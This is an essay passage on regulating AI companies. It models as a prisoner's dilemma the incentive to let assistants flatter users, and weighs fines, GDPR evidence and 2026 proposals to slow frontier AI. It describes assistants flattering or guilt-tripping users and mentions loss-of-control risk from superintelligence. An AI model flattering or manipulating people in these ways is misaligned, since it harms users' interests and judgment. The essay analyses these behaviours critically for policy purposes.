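A company can ease a shortage of engineers by hiring more. Some measures also serve two aims at once. For example, a regulator who asks for the results of trials a company has already run improves oversight while barely slowing development. Competition for users is harder to relieve, because hiring does not help. If people prefer an assistant that flatters them, a company that stops its assistant from doing so may lose them to a competitor whose assistant still does.

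### Two companies and a fine

Suppose Juniper has one rival assistant, Rowan, and each maker can keep or drop its assistant's interface constraints. The payoffs below are invented yearly profits.

| | Rowan's maker keeps its constraints | Rowan's maker drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper's maker keeps its constraints | 10 each | Juniper 6, Rowan 13 |
| Juniper's maker drops them | Juniper 13, Rowan 6 | 8 each |

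The makers of Juniper and Rowan face a prisoner's dilemma. Juniper's maker earns more by dropping its constraints, whether Rowan's maker keeps its own (13 rather than 10) or drops them (8 rather than 6). Rowan's maker faces the same choice, so both companies drop their constraints and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that drops its constraints. If p is the chance of detection and F is the fine, the expected penalty is p × F. A company that drops its constraints while its rival keeps them now earns 13 − p × F on average, which is less than 10 only if

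p × F > 3.

With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must therefore exceed 30, more than twice the highest yearly profit in the table. An expected penalty above 3 also exceeds the 2 points a company gains by dropping its constraints after its rival has. Each company then does better by keeping its constraints whatever the other does, so both keep them and earn 10.

If the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, a company still gains by dropping its constraints when its rival keeps them, but does better to keep them when its rival has dropped them. As a result, one company ends up flattering its users and the other doesn't. A regulator who looked only at the company that kept its constraints might conclude that the fine was high enough.

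The chance of detection matters as much as the fine. An auditor can find general flattery in a small sample of conversations, and if the chance of detection is 50%, a fine above 6 is enough to deter it. Flattery aimed at a few susceptible users might have a 2% chance of detection, which would require a fine above 150. Legal limits on fines make deterrence harder. If the maximum is 7% of yearly turnover, as it is for breaking the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and breaking the rule brings in an extra 1% of turnover, even the highest fine deters the company only if the chance of detection is above one in seven.

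A regulator can also fine the wrong companies. If it fines 10% of the companies that drop their constraints and, by mistake, 4% of those that keep them, dropping the constraints raises a company's chance of being fined by only 6 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 50 to deter companies.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real companies compete year after year, so one might keep its constraints for fear that its rival would retaliate. That deterrent is weaker in a market with ten companies, where nobody can watch everyone else. Customers may abandon an assistant they no longer trust, which would lower the payoff of 13. Payoffs also differ between companies, since a fine that a giant can absorb may bankrupt a start-up.

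The table omits users' losses. The payoffs also assume that the companies do better when both keep their constraints than when both drop them. If flattery increases chatbot use overall, each company might earn 12 without constraints, and neither would have a commercial reason to want a rule.

### When restraint is in a company's interest

Carlsmith argues that the race to build advanced AI may be less destructive than a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that could each build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

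If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, because your victory would be somewhat safer and you would prefer it anyway. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, including you, so holding back can be the better choice for purely selfish reasons.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The situation is stable if both countries race or if both hold back, so the outcome depends heavily on what each expects the other to do. A government that assumes its rival will cheat may bring about the race it fears. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real race works this way. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would race whatever anyone else did.

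The Juniper game would become a stag hunt if the payoff for being the only company to drop constraints fell from 13 to below 10, which might happen if a company expected a scandal. But a flattering assistant usually harms its users and not its maker, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too. Self-interest therefore probably gives companies less reason to avoid manipulation than to avoid catastrophe, so outside rules matter more for preventing manipulation.

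### What regulation has cost elsewhere

Regulation may also discourage people from building useful products, an effect the game doesn't include. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, looked for this effect in data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. It required developers to ask people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and erase their data (NBER, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*).

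Janßen and colleagues found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that new app launches fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimated that the law reduced long-run app use by about a third, and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay) by a similar share. These estimates don't include the value of better privacy.

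Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the study mostly measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it later removed those that didn't. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, also subject to the GDPR, lost roughly a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but had lost nearly as many before. The researchers add that Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

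The comparison with Apple seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps, but it is less relevant to the fall in new apps. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter reviews and changed search results discouraged newcomers, but they don't measure how much. They also accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and concluded that the timing didn't fit, though their critics say they overlooked the clean-up.

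Even if the true cost was much smaller, it probably burdened small developers most, because a system for handling permissions and erasure requests costs a small company nearly as much to build as it costs a large one. Independent audits of AI models would have the same effect. A rule against guilt-inducing farewells is different because a company can follow it at very little expense, though it loses the extra visits those farewells produce.

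Regulation can also encourage people to adopt a technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false trade-off. A US law passed in 2000 established that electronic signatures were valid, which helped online commerce grow. After the US aviation regulator set rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. In both cases the rules made clear what was legal. A precise definition of manipulation might help chatbot developers in the same way, while a vague one would leave them unsure what is allowed.

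Reducing flattery seems to hurt a chatbot's popularity more than its capability. It may even make answers more accurate, but people say they are more likely to return to a chatbot that approves of them. Fewer return visits would clearly hurt the company, but they would hurt users only if the visits were doing them some good.

### Restraint, resilience or narrow rules

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safe development of advanced AI depends on three abilities: safety progress (finding ways to make more capable systems safe), risk evaluation (judging how dangerous the next step would be) and capability restraint (slowing down or stopping when the danger is too great). He argues that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it, so society should make sure it can slow development, even though it doesn't yet know whether it will have to.

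A company can hold back alone if it is ahead of its rivals. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. But a company can delay only as long as its lead allows, and a rival may keep going. Carlsmith therefore favours national regulation that requires companies to satisfy a neutral third party that a system is safe, as aviation and nuclear power companies must.

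He is less confident about international agreements. They could concentrate control over AI in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that ignore them. Progress that was held back might also arrive all at once in a society that hasn't adapted to it. He still thinks the effort is worthwhile, but disagrees with campaigners who would largely abandon technical safety research to work on slowing AI down.

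Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can control who builds powerful AI. The knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Restrictions would also leave a few companies in control, and if one of their models leaked, a society that had relied on the restrictions would have little other protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Computer security improved because companies paid people to report flaws and then fixed those flaws, without restricting access to the internet. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps against attackers whether or not they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the approaches unavoidably conflict in one respect, because making powerful models widely available would help ordinary defenders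 but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* identifies three features that make a government measure extraordinary: acting on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricting people who aren't directly responsible, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification the essay requires for it.

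A law banning chatbot farewells that make users feel guilty for leaving would have none of the drawbacks of licensing powerful models. Researchers have found such farewells in popular apps, and the ban would apply to the companies whose products send them. A person could therefore oppose licences for powerful models and support interface constraints without contradiction. A review in the law journal Jotwell likewise argues that the case against extraordinary measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

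Resilience by itself would be a weak defence against manipulation, however, because nobody can remove people's wish for approval the way a software company can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. Telling users that they are talking to an AI hardly reduces its influence on them. Resilience also requires many agencies to cooperate for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is poor at this.

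The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that their policies may be right but rejects their reasoning. It argues that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. For the same reason, it warns against slowing the development of defences while adversaries improve their means of attack.

Ambrose wants rules that target specific harms to children. She agrees that child suicides and other recent cases show a clear need for regulation, but thinks legislators are copying social media bills that rely on vague definitions of harm and on the idea of online addiction. She prefers precise definitions, more research and digital literacy lessons. Narrow rules interfere less with useful products, so they conflict less with capability progress. But someone must first document the harm, which is difficult when a product affects many people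 slightly.

### Safety measures that allow a worse failure

A safety measure might do harm by letting a dangerous system grow. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. Giving her the chalk would be a mistake, because she would climb higher before falling.

Their argument has four premises. An AI system will eventually suffer a serious safety failure. The more powerful we expect it to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures raise the power we should expect it to have when it first fails. And we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to choose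 a premise to reject.

In response to the objection that failure isn't certain, Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if AI strengthened protection and attack equally, attackers would sometimes be ahead, and safeguards might need to fail only once for the damage to be done.

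Someone who accepts that failure is coming can try to limit the damage. One could also argue that the good a system does before it fails, or what people learn from a larger failure, outweighs the harm.

The argument is about catastrophes, since Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Everyday flattery harms people a little at a time from the first day, rather than in one large event, so a constraint that reduces it starts to help immediately.

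The argument is stronger when applied to trust. An assistant that behaves well for years attracts more users, who rely on it for more decisions, so a bad update does more damage. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would have done less harm in a product nobody trusted. This is a good reason for a company to make sure it can withdraw an update quickly, but it doesn't justify making the assistant less trustworthy.

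### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,171 signatures in a later count. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, much like the companies in the Juniper game. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

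Amodei made his own call for a slower pace on 12 September. The four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. Companies with the most advanced models would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block a release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

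The other two principles would slow development directly. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from training or releasing models above a certain level of capability if safety hadn't improved to match. Amodei would leave a qualified agency to set that level.

Anthropic also took steps of its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

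OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as companies proved their safeguards. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring general capability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models.

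A common measure would help companies check on one another, but perplexity has serious weaknesses. Pachocki concedes that it doesn't directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and new reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. UA.News notes that companies also calculate perplexity differently, and that OpenAI hasn't said what would happen to a company that broke the limit. In the Juniper game, a rule with no penalty changes nothing for either company.

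A private agreement between the companies to slow down would be legally risky, because competition authorities might treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would remove that obstacle and also bind companies that never wanted to slow down.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In remarks reported in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the objection, but he doesn't specify the size cutoff, which will determine how much the rules cost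 newcomers.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public, and companies lose influence as an issue becomes politically important. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry should slow down, but he has an obvious interest because his company sells the equipment for training new models. The AI companies may have an interest in slowing down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that a slower race would save them enormous amounts of money and make it easier for investors to see how they will make a profit.

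Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is ready. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. It continued to release new products on schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The objection supports Amodei's case for outside evaluators, who could check such claims.

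Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, and that it sets a badly inadequate example of safety. Ya Libnan reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models completely. Amodei considers a complete stop neither possible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to reach powerful AI first. Eleven weeks after his September essay, no new law had followed.

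The tests in Amodei's proposal cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, but not flattery or pressure on users. Delaying the training of a future model also doesn't change how today's assistants treat people. Congress could therefore pass all five principles and Juniper could still flatter its users. But Congress could also have the evaluators inside each company check updates for flattery before release. Because these evaluators would have an employee's access, they could read the reward signal, the results of user trials and any internal complaints about flattery.
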